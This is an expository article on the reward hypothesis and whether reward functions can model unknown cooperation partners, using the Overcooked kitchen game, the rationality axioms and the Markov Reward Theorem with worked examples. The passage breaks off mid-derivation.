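# The reward hypothesis and the modelling of future partners and users by reward functions

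## What the reward hypothesis says and how it came to be applied to unknown partners

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is roughly that having a goal amounts to wanting the largest possible total of some number received step by step, called the reward. The hypothesis comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, using numerical feedback.

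The hypothesis has since acquired a practical use in training AI systems to cooperate with people or machines that their builders have never met. Because these partners are not available for training, the builders guess what they might want, write each guess as a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each step of experience), and train a separate program to collect as much of that reward as it can. That program then stands in for the missing partner. The reward hypothesis is the justification for this procedure, but it supports less of it than one might expect.

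### A kitchen for two

Research on unknown partners repeatedly uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two players share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and scores in the experiments are totals over 400 steps.

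This game can be described in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. Each cook is an *agent*, something that observes and acts. The *state* is everything in the kitchen that affects what can happen next: the cooks' positions and directions, the contents of the pots, and the items on the counters. At every step, each agent takes one of six *actions*: move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. The reward function here gives 20 for each step on which a cook delivers a soup and 0 for every other step. This is a *Markov reward*, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

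The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a game, so ten soups make a return of 200. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying whatever arrives at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a soup served at step 60 adds $20 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 10.9$ to the return, and another at step 120 adds about 6.0. Together they add about 16.9, compared with 40 without discounting. Discounting makes earlier soups count for more and keeps the total finite in a game that never ends. Because policies and kitchens can both involve chance, training aims to maximise the *expected* return, the average over all the ways the game might go.

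### Sutton's sentence, phrase by phrase

The reward hypothesis, as Sutton proposed it, is that whatever people mean by "goals" and "purposes" can be "well thought of as" maximising one quantity. An agent receives a scalar signal, called reward, at each step, and the quantity is the expected value of that signal's cumulative sum. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) credits the hypothesis to Sutton in 2004 and cites later statements of it by Michael Littman (2017) and by Sutton with Andrew Barto (2018). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to Sutton and Littman.

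Almost every phrase commits its user to something.

Bowling and colleagues read a goal as a preference relation that ranks histories (sequences of observations and actions) and lotteries over histories (sets of possible histories with a probability for each) from worse to better. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if a goal were only "follow this particular policy", the hypothesis would be trivially true, at least for a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. The reward would be +1 whenever the agent's action matches the policy and −1 whenever it does not. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals" and "purposes".

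Only the expected value of the return, meaning its average, counts. If one pair of cooks serves ten soups half the time and none otherwise, and a second pair serves five soups every time, both average 100 points and are equally good under the game's own reward. A kitchen owner who prefers the steadier pair needs a different reward, perhaps one that gives fewer points for each additional soup. That reward depends on how many soups have already been served, so the state must now include the count.

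*Cumulative sum.* The worth of a whole game is the worth of its steps added up, after any discounting.

The signal is *scalar*, meaning a single number, so everything the agent cares about must trade off against everything else at some rate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function therefore cannot encode goals that involve incomparable options or values with no common measure. Sutton accepts this. In an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he granted that weighing a good home life against a good work life can seem impossible, but said that people make such trades all the time and are good at it.

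The hypothesis describes reward as a "received" signal, so someone or something has to supply the number. Bowling and colleagues consider two cases: the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, or an outside observer, such as the agent's designer, provides it. Stand-in partners complicate this because a researcher writes the reward and a program maximises it, but the preferences supposedly belong to an absent third party.

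The vaguest phrase in the hypothesis is "well thought of as", and Bowling and colleagues give it a demanding sense. For any goal, there must be a reward function and a discount that rank all policies in the same order as the goal does. Agreement about which policy is best is not enough. On that reading, they neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis, which holds exactly when the preferences obey a certain set of axioms.

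According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the reward hypothesis was originally meant to organise thought about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done in economics. Sutton never offered it as a theorem, and he told AIhub that a single number was "like my null hypothesis", to be held for as long as possible. He also suggested that people may themselves be very complicated reward maximisers. That goes further than the hypothesis, which concerns what goals are, not how well anyone pursues them. When Sutton debated the subject with the philosopher Julia Haas in 2023, the fit to human beings was still one of the questions under discussion, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*.

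### A different claim: reward is enough

A second hypothesis with a similar name often appears alongside the first. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their example is a squirrel that, to keep hunger down, must recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals. Maximising one simple reward in a rich enough world therefore requires perception, motor control, memory and social skill.

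Under the reward hypothesis, every goal has a corresponding reward. *Reward is enough* makes a different claim, that a capable learner given one of many possible rewards in a complex world will develop intelligence. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two claims. Either could be true without the other. For example, some human goals might have no reward function, even if squirrel-like rewards are enough to produce intelligence.

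*Reward is enough* argues that an agent that cannot tell in advance which strategies others will follow must, to maximise reward, find behaviour that works against any of them. A cook with an unknown partner should also behave this way. But the argument concerns an agent whose environment already contains those others. An agent that trains in simulation meets only the partners its designers put there, and the difficulty is where to get those partners.

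### Why strangers are hard

The easiest partner to provide for an agent in training is a copy of itself. This method, *self-play*, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues explain why it transfers so badly to cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help. In their small example, an agent that plans for a payoff of 3 gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. When both players share the payoff, the same kind of mistake hurts both, so an agent that counts on its partner to help reach 8 ends up with 1.

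Two copies that train together can also settle on a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if everyone follows it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simple example in which robots learn through self-play to avoid each other by swerving. Each training run settles at random on left or right, so robots from separate runs crash half the time when paired. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a meaning no human partner would guess.

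Self-play agents also develop conventions in the kitchen. In one layout, Carroll and colleagues' agents used only the top pot. When a human filled the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually went round in only one direction for a given part of the job and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that agents from the same project fail even in the simplest layout, where players need to do little more than stay out of each other's way. If a human player leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stop in a corner or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, although they have all the skills to make more soup.

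In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) gave the name *zero-shot coordination* to the problem of cooperating with partners an agent has never seen, including people, without further training once they meet. Their method uses the symmetries of a game. For example, a policy that still works when left and right swap places cannot depend on an arbitrary choice between them. This helps against conventions that rest on a symmetry, but it gives no information about what a particular stranger will want to do.

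Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit from Shanghai Jiao Tong University for testing such agents, state the aim formally. Call the agent under construction the *ego agent* and those it will meet in use its *deployment-time partners*. For two players, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \Pi_{\text{test}}}\left[\,J(\pi, \pi')\,\right],$$

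where $J$ is the expected return of the pair and $\Pi_{\text{test}}$ is the set of deployment-time partners, each equally likely. As mathematics this is simple enough. The trouble is that nobody has $\Pi_{\text{test}}$.

One could sample it by recruiting people. Carroll and colleagues paid 60 users to play, each with one of three agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played a 200-step game with each of six agents. Their games covered two kitchen layouts, while simulated partners covered the five original layouts and 100 generated ones. The difference shows how relying on people limits the scale of testing, and training needs far more games than testing does. Wang and colleagues compare kinds of test partner and rate human players as expensive and impossible to reproduce, but also as diverse and matching the conditions of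 real use.

Another way is to copy people. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between humans in each layout and trained networks to imitate the moves. An agent that practised with such an imitation did significantly better with real users than the self-play agents did. It did best in three of the five layouts and about as well as the best of the other agents in the remaining two. But the imitations sometimes got stuck, so the researchers had them move at random to break free. In two layouts, the imitations were poor models of human play. Each new layout also required new recordings.

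### From the hypothesis to the stand-in partner

Wang and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis twice, once as inspiration and once as the basis of their method. Both times, they take from it the assumption that partners' requirements "can be represented as reward functions". They conclude that one can approximate the partners by training policies to maximise those functions. The approach is attractive because it needs no recordings of real partners. A researcher can write a hundred reward functions in an afternoon and have a computer train a partner on each.

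A cook might like plating and serving soup but dislike fetching onions. Reasoning from this person to a useful stand-in for them takes five steps.

1. **Requirements are goals.** What the cook needs from the game, or tends to do in it, counts as a goal.
2. **Goals are rewards.** Some reward function ranks ways of playing as the cook would rank them.
3. **The rewards lie in a chosen class.** That function, or one close to it, is among those the researcher considers. Wang and colleagues use event-based rewards, which add weights for countable events to the game's own score: so much for picking up a dish, so much off for picking up an onion.
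4. **Maximising the reward reproduces the behaviour.** A policy trained on the function plays as the cook plays.
5. **Success with the stand-in predicts success with the person.** An ego agent that does well beside the trained policy will do well beside the cook.

Of the steps on the list, the reward hypothesis covers only the one from goals to rewards, and only when preferences satisfy the axioms. Wang and colleagues support the hypothesis partly by citing a paper by Bowling and colleagues, whose main result is that the hypothesis fails for preferences that break those axioms.

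Whether requirements can be treated as goals depends on whose requirements they are. Wang and colleagues write in one place of the partners' requirements and in another of requirements *for* the partners, which sounds more like a designer's list of the people a product ought to cope with. Such a list may well be a goal in the sense of the hypothesis, but a partner's habits often are not. Someone who always walks clockwise round the ring, for example, may have no preference for doing so. A researcher could still reward each clockwise step, using the +1 and −1 trick from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, and the trained policy would go clockwise. But the researcher doesn't know the person's policy, and would need to know it to write that reward.

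Choosing a class of reward functions takes a separate assumption, because the hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues formalise it, concerns only whether a suitable reward function exists and gives no method for finding it. Sutton remarked in the AIhub interview that "we don't know what our rewards are", which suggests that a stranger's would also be hard to write down. Wang and colleagues concede that event-based rewards take careful handcrafting and may not fully represent real partners, because the relevant events are hard to list completely. In Carroll and colleagues' original kitchen, small bonuses for steps such as putting an onion in the pot sped up early learning and then faded to zero, so a badly chosen bonus would not have altered the final objective. In a stand-in partner, the event weights are part of the objective, so a wrong weight models someone with different preferences.

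The argument uses "consequently" to infer behaviour from a reward, but that inference is too strong. A person can play badly even when their goal can be expressed perfectly as a reward. Carroll and colleagues found that people moved much more slowly than an optimal planner assumed, and that they learned an agent's habits during a game and worked around them. A policy trained to maximise reward and then frozen neither moves that slowly nor adapts during play. A reward also does not always determine a single way of playing. If moving clockwise and anticlockwise earn the same return, training a stand-in for the person on that reward reintroduces the private conventions of self-play.

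No theorem about preferences can show whether success with stand-ins carries over to people, so this has to be tested by experiment. Wang and colleagues do so by comparing how algorithms rank with their generated partners and with human players. Carroll and colleagues' study, which used imitations of people rather than reward maximisers as stand-ins, gives an early indication. Their human-aware agent kept its overall lead when 60 real users replaced the simulated human, but the lead shrank. They suspect the lead shrank because real people adapted to the self-play agents, which the simulated human could not do.

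## When a goal can be written as a reward function

Bowling and colleagues interpret the reward hypothesis strictly. In their reading, a goal has a reward function when some reward and discount give the same ranking of all policies as the goal does. Their main theorem lists five axioms that a goal must satisfy to have a reward function. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The fifth concerns time and allows the reward to depend only on the latest step.

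In a simplified kitchen, every time step is one whole job, such as serving a soup or chopping an onion. A step, written $t$, pairs what the cook observes with what the cook then does. A history $h$ is a finite sequence of steps, $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with $t$ and continues with $h$, and $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. The cook's goal is a preference relation on lotteries over histories. $A \succsim B$ means the cook likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ means the cook likes them equally.

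Preferences over lotteries are needed because a ranking of the histories alone leaves out how much better one history is than another. Suppose the cook ranks two soups above one and one above none. That ranking doesn't determine whether the cook should choose one soup for certain or a coin toss between two soups and none.

The goal does not depend on the kitchen's rules. The rules matter once the cook follows a policy, because for each length, the policy and the rules together determine a lottery over histories of that length. Bowling and colleagues assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the cook likes the first policy's lottery at least as much as the second's. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this as a natural way to get from histories to policies, but only one of several.

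### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries $A$ and $B$, $A \succsim B$, or $B \succsim A$, or both. The cook may be indifferent between four soups with a filthy counter and three soups with a clean one, but completeness rules out having no view on how they compare.

Transitivity rules out cycles by requiring that if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$. A cook who likes serving at least as much as plating, and plating at least as much as chopping, must like serving at least as much as chopping.

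Independence concerns what happens when the same third possibility $C$ dilutes both options. For every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \;\succsim\; pB + (1-p)C.$$

Suppose the cook would rather serve than chop, but there is a 30% chance that the gas fails and nobody does any work. Under the independence axiom, the cook should still choose serving. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, by Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh, defends the axiom with an argument in which chance has already settled the matter but the chooser has not yet heard the result. The choice makes no difference if the gas has failed, and serving is better if it has not. The argument is persuasive, though independence made early readers sceptical of the whole theory.

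By continuity, whenever $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is a break-even probability $p$ at which

$$pA + (1-p)C \sim B.$$

If the cook prefers serving to chopping and chopping to doing nothing, then under the axiom some chance of serving, with doing nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as chopping for certain. The axiom is harder to accept when $C$, the worst outcome, is a disaster such as a kitchen fire. The cook must then accept some small enough risk of fire in order to serve instead of chop, so a cook who would risk no fire at all for a soup violates the axiom.

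Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation obeys these four axioms if and only if there is a *utility function* $u$, a rule that gives a number to each lottery, with two properties:

$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(h_i).$$

The numbers put lotteries in the same order as the cook does, and a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising expected utility in 1738, to explain why people do not value a gamble at its average payout. The theorem derives Bernoulli's proposal from the axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) therefore treats the theorem as a way to identify the settings where maximising one number is appropriate.

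The proof constructs the utilities from break-even probabilities. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the cook is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Independence then guarantees that ranking lotteries by their average utility matches the cook's preferences.

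The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, and this is the only freedom the theorem leaves. Any other suitable utility function has the form $au + b$ with $a > 0$, just as Fahrenheit temperatures are a stretched and shifted version of Celsius ones. Abel and Ho say that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, only through the preferences it stands for. So if a researcher gives one modelled cook 7 for a soup and another cook 5, the numbers don't show which cook wants soup more.

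### A reward that needs the whole history

These four axioms are already enough for a reward of a kind. Choose the utility function for which $u(\varepsilon) = 0$, and define the reward for taking step $t$ after history $h$ as the utility it adds:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Over a game with steps $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$, the rewards add up to

$$\big[u(t_1) - u(\varepsilon)\big] + \big[u(t_1 t_2) - u(t_1)\big] + \dots + \big[u(t_1 \cdots t_n) - u(t_1 \cdots t_{n-1})\big].$$

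Every term except the last utility and $u(\varepsilon)$ cancels, so the total is the utility of the whole game. Maximising expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially for any goal that obeys the four axioms.

The difficulty is that the reward for a step can depend on the history $h$ before it. Suppose a cook's utilities are $u(\text{serve}) = 10$, $u(\text{chop}) = 2$ and $u(\text{serve}, \text{chop}) = 11.8$. Chopping earns 2 as the first job but only $11.8 - 10 = 1.8$ after serving a soup. After a longer history it might earn 5 or −3, because the four axioms don't limit how the past can change the value of a step.

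A learner can do very little with such a reward. With six actions and 400 steps, as in the Overcooked experiments, there are $6^{400}$ possible sequences of actions, roughly 1 followed by 311 zeros. Training would almost never visit the same long history twice, and what the learner learned after one history might not hold after another. Bowling and colleagues add that computing the reward requires complete memory of the past, which may be beyond any bounded agent or observer. Such a reward is no easier to use for a researcher who wants to model a partner. To write $r(t;h)$ down, the researcher would have to know how much the partner values every possible game, and would then have no need to guess at the partner's requirements.

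### Removing the history

A reward that ignores the past requires an assumption about how preferences behave over time. Economists had long made such assumptions for streams of income and consumption, and Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for discounted utility in 1960. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) examines such assumptions for agents that act under uncertainty, and begins with a case that the usual fixed discount cannot handle.

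A walker follows the side of a cliff forever, on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back. These values do not look irrational. But if the discount is 0.9 and the rewards are chosen to give the best plans their correct values, staying on the high path is valued at −30 and staying on the middle path at −20. Both values are wrong, and they rank the middle path above the high path. Pitis proved that no other fixed discount below 1 fixes this if the reward can depend only on the walker's current path and action.

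Pitis therefore derived the discount from axioms instead of assuming it. In this framework, preferences are over *prospects*, which pair a state with a policy to follow from there. Pitis avoided bare histories because they leave out what might have happened. For example, judging a walk that risked a dangerous stretch but missed it involves assuming what the walker would have done there. Pitis added three axioms to the four classical ones. The first requires two policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state to be equally good. The second requires the first $n$ steps of a plan to determine its utility in the limit as $n$ grows. The derivation relies most on the third, *dynamic consistency*, which requires that if one plan is better than another before the agent takes an action that both share, it is still better immediately afterwards.

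Given these axioms, the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\Pi$ is

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This has the familiar form of a reward now plus a discounted future, but the discount $\Gamma$ can differ from one state and action to the next. It can even exceed 1, provided that discounting wins out in the long run. Earlier economists with almost the same formula had capped the discount at 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of steps has a bounded utility, and repeating a step with a discount above 1 would push utility past any bound. Pitis objected that many conceivable sequences can never occur, such as a chess game in which a player moves a pawn to e4 on every turn, and that an agent needs no opinion about them.

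Pitis showed that for any fixed discount $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the true values of the best policy and of policies that depart from it for a single action. A fixed discount is therefore still enough for someone who wants only the best policy and can find it. But it may reverse the ranking of worse policies, as in the cliff example, so it can fail Bowling and colleagues' standard.

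*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) builds on Pitis's formula to study agents that choose at random but favour better actions. It applies the rationality axioms only to lotteries in which nature picks a plan before anyone acts, and the plan itself contains no randomness. With this restriction, the axioms alone give the formula only for futures in which the agent follows a fixed plan. Extending the formula to agents that choose at random requires a further assumption.

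Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh found a shorter route. They returned to preferences over lotteries of finite histories and added a single axiom to the classical four, which they call *memorylessness*. For any history $\tau$ that ends in some state, and any lotteries $L$ and $M$ over what happens from that state on,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

Past events do not change the ranking of what might come next. A cook who would rather chop than wash up would still rather chop after serving a soup.

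This axiom leads to a reward because utility functions leave so little freedom. Fix a step $t$. By memorylessness, $u(t \cdot L)$ ranks the lotteries $L$ in the same order as $u(L)$ does. Both are utility functions for the same preferences, so one must be a stretched and shifted version of the other:

$$u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

The shift $r(t)$ is a reward, and the stretch $m(t)$ multiplies everything that comes later. This replaces one number for each history with two numbers for each step. As with Pitis's $\Gamma$, the multiplier need not be below 1.

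Many applications go further and simply add up rewards, as the Overcooked score does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that this requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*. Suppose two lotteries each contain, with equal probability, a history that begins in the same way. Additivity requires that replacing that beginning with another one that ends in the same state never changes which lottery the cook prefers, even if the other parts of the two lotteries differ. To see why this forces $m(t) = 1$, start from an indifference that nobody could dispute:

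$$\tfrac12 h + \tfrac12 \varepsilon \;\sim\; \tfrac12 \varepsilon + \tfrac12 h.$$

Now put $t$ in front of the first item on each side. Additivity preserves the indifference, so

$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot h) + \tfrac12 \varepsilon \;\sim\; \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 h.$$

In terms of utilities, this means $r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h)$, so $m(t)$ must be 1 unless $u(h)$ is zero. The cook in the earlier example violates additivity, because serving and then chopping is worth 11.8, not 12.

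The difference matters in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a plain sum of rewards may describe a person's preferences poorly unless those preferences are known to satisfy additivity. They also describe a stricter axiom for cases where only the result counts, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not gymnastics, where the manner of getting there counts too. Under this axiom, the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

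### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom has the same purpose as memorylessness but includes the discount explicitly. Their idea is that a step taken first should shrink the difference between any two futures by a fixed factor. In terms of utilities, for every step $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

An axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues rewrite this as an indifference between two lotteries. Moving the negative terms across and dividing by $1 + \gamma(t)$ turns the coefficients into probabilities. Write $p$ for $1/(1+\gamma(t))$, so that $1-p$ is $\gamma(t)/(1+\gamma(t))$. The axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is then

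$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A.$$

Here $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The easiest case to picture is $\gamma(t) = 1$. Two futures are then equally likely, and one of them will start with an extra step $t$. The axiom requires the cook not to mind which one is delayed, even if one future is much better than the other.

The reward follows in a few lines. Take the utility function with $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ and define $r(t) = u(t)$, the utility of a game that consists of $t$ alone. Apply the axiom with $A = h$ and $B = \varepsilon$, writing $\gamma$ for $\gamma(t)$:

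$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot h) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\varepsilon \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,t + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,h.$$

Equally good lotteries have equal utilities, and the utility of a lottery is the average over its outcomes:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,u(t\cdot h) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,u(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,u(t) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,u(h).$$

Multiply both sides by $1+\gamma$:

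$$u(t\cdot h) + \gamma\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma\,u(h).$$

Since $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ and $u(t) = r(t)$,

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Conversely, if utilities have this form, then $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot B) - \gamma u(B)$ both equal $r(t)$, and setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom. Preferences therefore obey the five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a step-dependent discount represent them, a result Bowling and colleagues call the *Markov Reward Theorem*. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor.

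For the cook in the example, $r(\text{serve}) = 10$ and $r(\text{chop}) = 2$, and the formula gives

$$11.8 = 10 + \gamma(\text{serve}) \times 2, \qquad \gamma(\text{serve}) = \frac{11.8 - 10}{2} = 0.9.$$

This value is consistent with the axiom, whose two probabilities are $1/1.9 \approx 0.526$ and $0.9/1.9 \approx 0.474$. A 52.6% chance of serving and then chopping, and otherwise nothing, has utility $0.526 \times 11.8 \approx 6.21$. A 52.6% chance of serving alone, and otherwise chopping alone, has the same utility, $0.526 \times 10 + 0.474 \times 2 \approx 6.21$.

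One such calculation does not show that the cook obeys the axiom, because three utilities will nearly always yield some value for $\gamma$. Under the axiom, the same value must hold for every continuation. If plating a soup is worth 5 by itself, then serving followed by plating must be worth $10 + 0.9 \times 5 = 14.5$. A cook who values that sequence at 13 discounts plating by 0.6 and chopping by 0.9 after the same step, so no Markov reward defined on these steps fits the cook's preferences.

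Applying the formula repeatedly to a game of three steps gives

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

As with the reward that depended on the whole history, a new step adds $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, but this amount is now $r(t)$ multiplied by the discounts of all the steps before it. Chopping after serving still adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. The past affects the amount only through the product of those discounts, which multiplies every possible future equally, so the cook can ignore it when choosing what to do next.

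The formula covers several familiar objectives. If $\gamma(t)$ is the same number below 1 at every step, the objective is the ordinary discounted return. If it is 1 everywhere, rewards add up without discounting, and the comparison can also identify which policy has the higher average reward in a game that never ends. A step with $\gamma(t) = 0$ ends an episode, since nothing after it counts. In each case the preferences determine the discount, so a researcher who invents different rewards for a hundred partners but trains them all with one discount has assumed that they all weigh delay the same way.

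Temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom if $\gamma(t)$ may take any positive value, and to their additivity axiom if $\gamma(t) = 1$ for every step. Bowling and colleagues state the first equivalence for $\gamma(t) = 0$ as well, but their proof assumes a positive value, and zero breaks memorylessness. A step with $\gamma(t) = 0$ ends the game, after which a cook who preferred serving to chopping becomes indifferent between them. The fifth axiom therefore allows a game to end, which memorylessness does not. It also rules out steps that magnify the future, which both memorylessness and Pitis's axioms allow.

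### Getting the numbers from a partner

In principle, we can obtain someone's reward function by asking them for break-even probabilities. Suppose the best game is to serve and then chop, and the worst is no game. We then ask the partner what chance of the best game, with no game otherwise, would be as good as serving for certain. The cook in the example would answer 84.7%, which is $10/11.8$. For chopping, the answer would be 16.9%, or $2/11.8$. If the best game has utility 1, these answers are the rewards for the two steps, and the discount is $(1 - 0.847)/0.169$, or about 0.9. Multiplying the rewards by 11.8 gives the original 10 and 2, and this change of scale doesn't affect the preferences.

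Small errors in the answers have large effects on the discount. A partner who said 82% and 16%, each off by less than three percentage points, would appear to have a discount of $0.18/0.16 = 1.125$, which is above the permitted maximum. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the partner had no suitable reward function.

Bowling and colleagues turn the questioning into an algorithm that builds a complete reward function. It needs access to the preference between any two lotteries. Its list of outcomes contains the empty history, every possible single step $t$, and every step performed twice in a row, $t \cdot t$. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

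1. Sort the list from worst to best by comparing pairs.
2. Find each outcome's break-even probability against the best and worst outcomes, closing in on it by trial until the remaining error is within a chosen tolerance.
3. Shift the resulting utilities so that the empty history has utility 0.
4. Set $r(t) = u(t)$ and $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$.

The last formula follows from the theorem, since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)r(t)$. If serving twice is worth 19, the discount for serving is $19/10 - 1 = 0.9$, as calculated earlier. The formula divides by zero when $u(t) = 0$. In Overcooked's own scoring, only deliveries earn points, so this happens for every other step. We can instead follow $t$ with another history $h$ whose utility is not zero and use $\gamma(t) = [u(t \cdot h) - u(t)]/u(h)$, as in the worked example.

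The amount of work depends on the number of different steps, not on how long the games last. With $n$ possible pairs of observation and action, the list has about $2n$ entries, and the running time grows in proportion to $n \log n$. This is much faster than valuing every history separately, and Bowling and colleagues have published a short Python implementation. It would still be a lot of work for a person. A kitchen with only 1,000 distinguishable observations and six actions has 6,000 steps, and sorting the 12,000 outcomes would take around 160,000 comparisons before the search for break-even probabilities began.

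The algorithm also assumes that the axioms hold. Its queries cover serving twice and plating twice but never serving and then plating, so it would assign a reward function to the inconsistent cook of the previous example without detecting the inconsistency.

### The agent's goal and the designer's

So far the cook has both held the preferences and maximised the reward. Bowling and colleagues call such goals *subjective*, because the preferences rank histories of the agent's own observations and actions. *Objective* goals belong to someone else, usually the agent's designer, and rank histories of what that other party observes. The terms refer to whose experience the preferences are about, not to how far they are a matter of taste.

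The theorem also holds for objective goals if the designer's observations replace the agent's steps. The designer calculates each reward, applies the discount, and passes the result to the agent. In the example, an agent that serves and then chops for the cook would receive 10 and then 1.8.

More goals have a Markov reward in this setting because the designer may observe more than the agent does. Suppose a kitchen owner values the first soup at 10 points, the second at 9 and the third at 8, and the cook cannot see how many soups have gone out. No Markov reward on the cook's steps fits these values. The first two soups require a discount of 0.9, which makes three soups worth $10 + 0.9 \times 19 = 27.1$ instead of the owner's 27. If the owner keeps a tally, the reward depends only on the owner's latest observation, which includes the tally. Bowling and colleagues describe the general version,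 in which the designer's record includes a small machine that tracks whatever part of the past matters. The reward is then easy to define, although a cook who can't see the tally may still need memory to act well on it.

A partner modelled from outside falls under objective goals. A researcher computes the stand-in's reward from a record of the game, so the theorem applies only if the partner's preferences can be expressed as a ranking of the histories in that record. Suppose a partner hates being blocked, but the record contains only counts of items picked up and soups served. Two games may then look identical in the record although the partner strongly prefers one, and any reward computed from the record will be the same for both. Recording the full state of the kitchen at every step would preserve the difference, but the algorithm would then need answers to many more questions, and a partner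 nobody has met cannot answer any of them.

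## Goals that one reward function cannot express

The five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, so a goal that no Markov reward can express either breaks at least one of them or is not a ranking of lotteries over histories.

How much this matters depends on what the reward has to do. The +1 and −1 trick is enough to make one fixed policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the same stricter standard as Bowling and colleagues, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward must therefore also correctly evaluate the imperfect policies that training does find, including most stand-in partners.

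### Goals that depend on the past

Suppose a partner wants onion soup ($O$) and tomato soup ($T$) to alternate. Serving a soup is one step, and the partner's utilities are $u(O) = u(T) = 1$, $u(OT) = 3$ and $u(OO) = 1$. If a Markov reward fits these preferences, then $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, which gives

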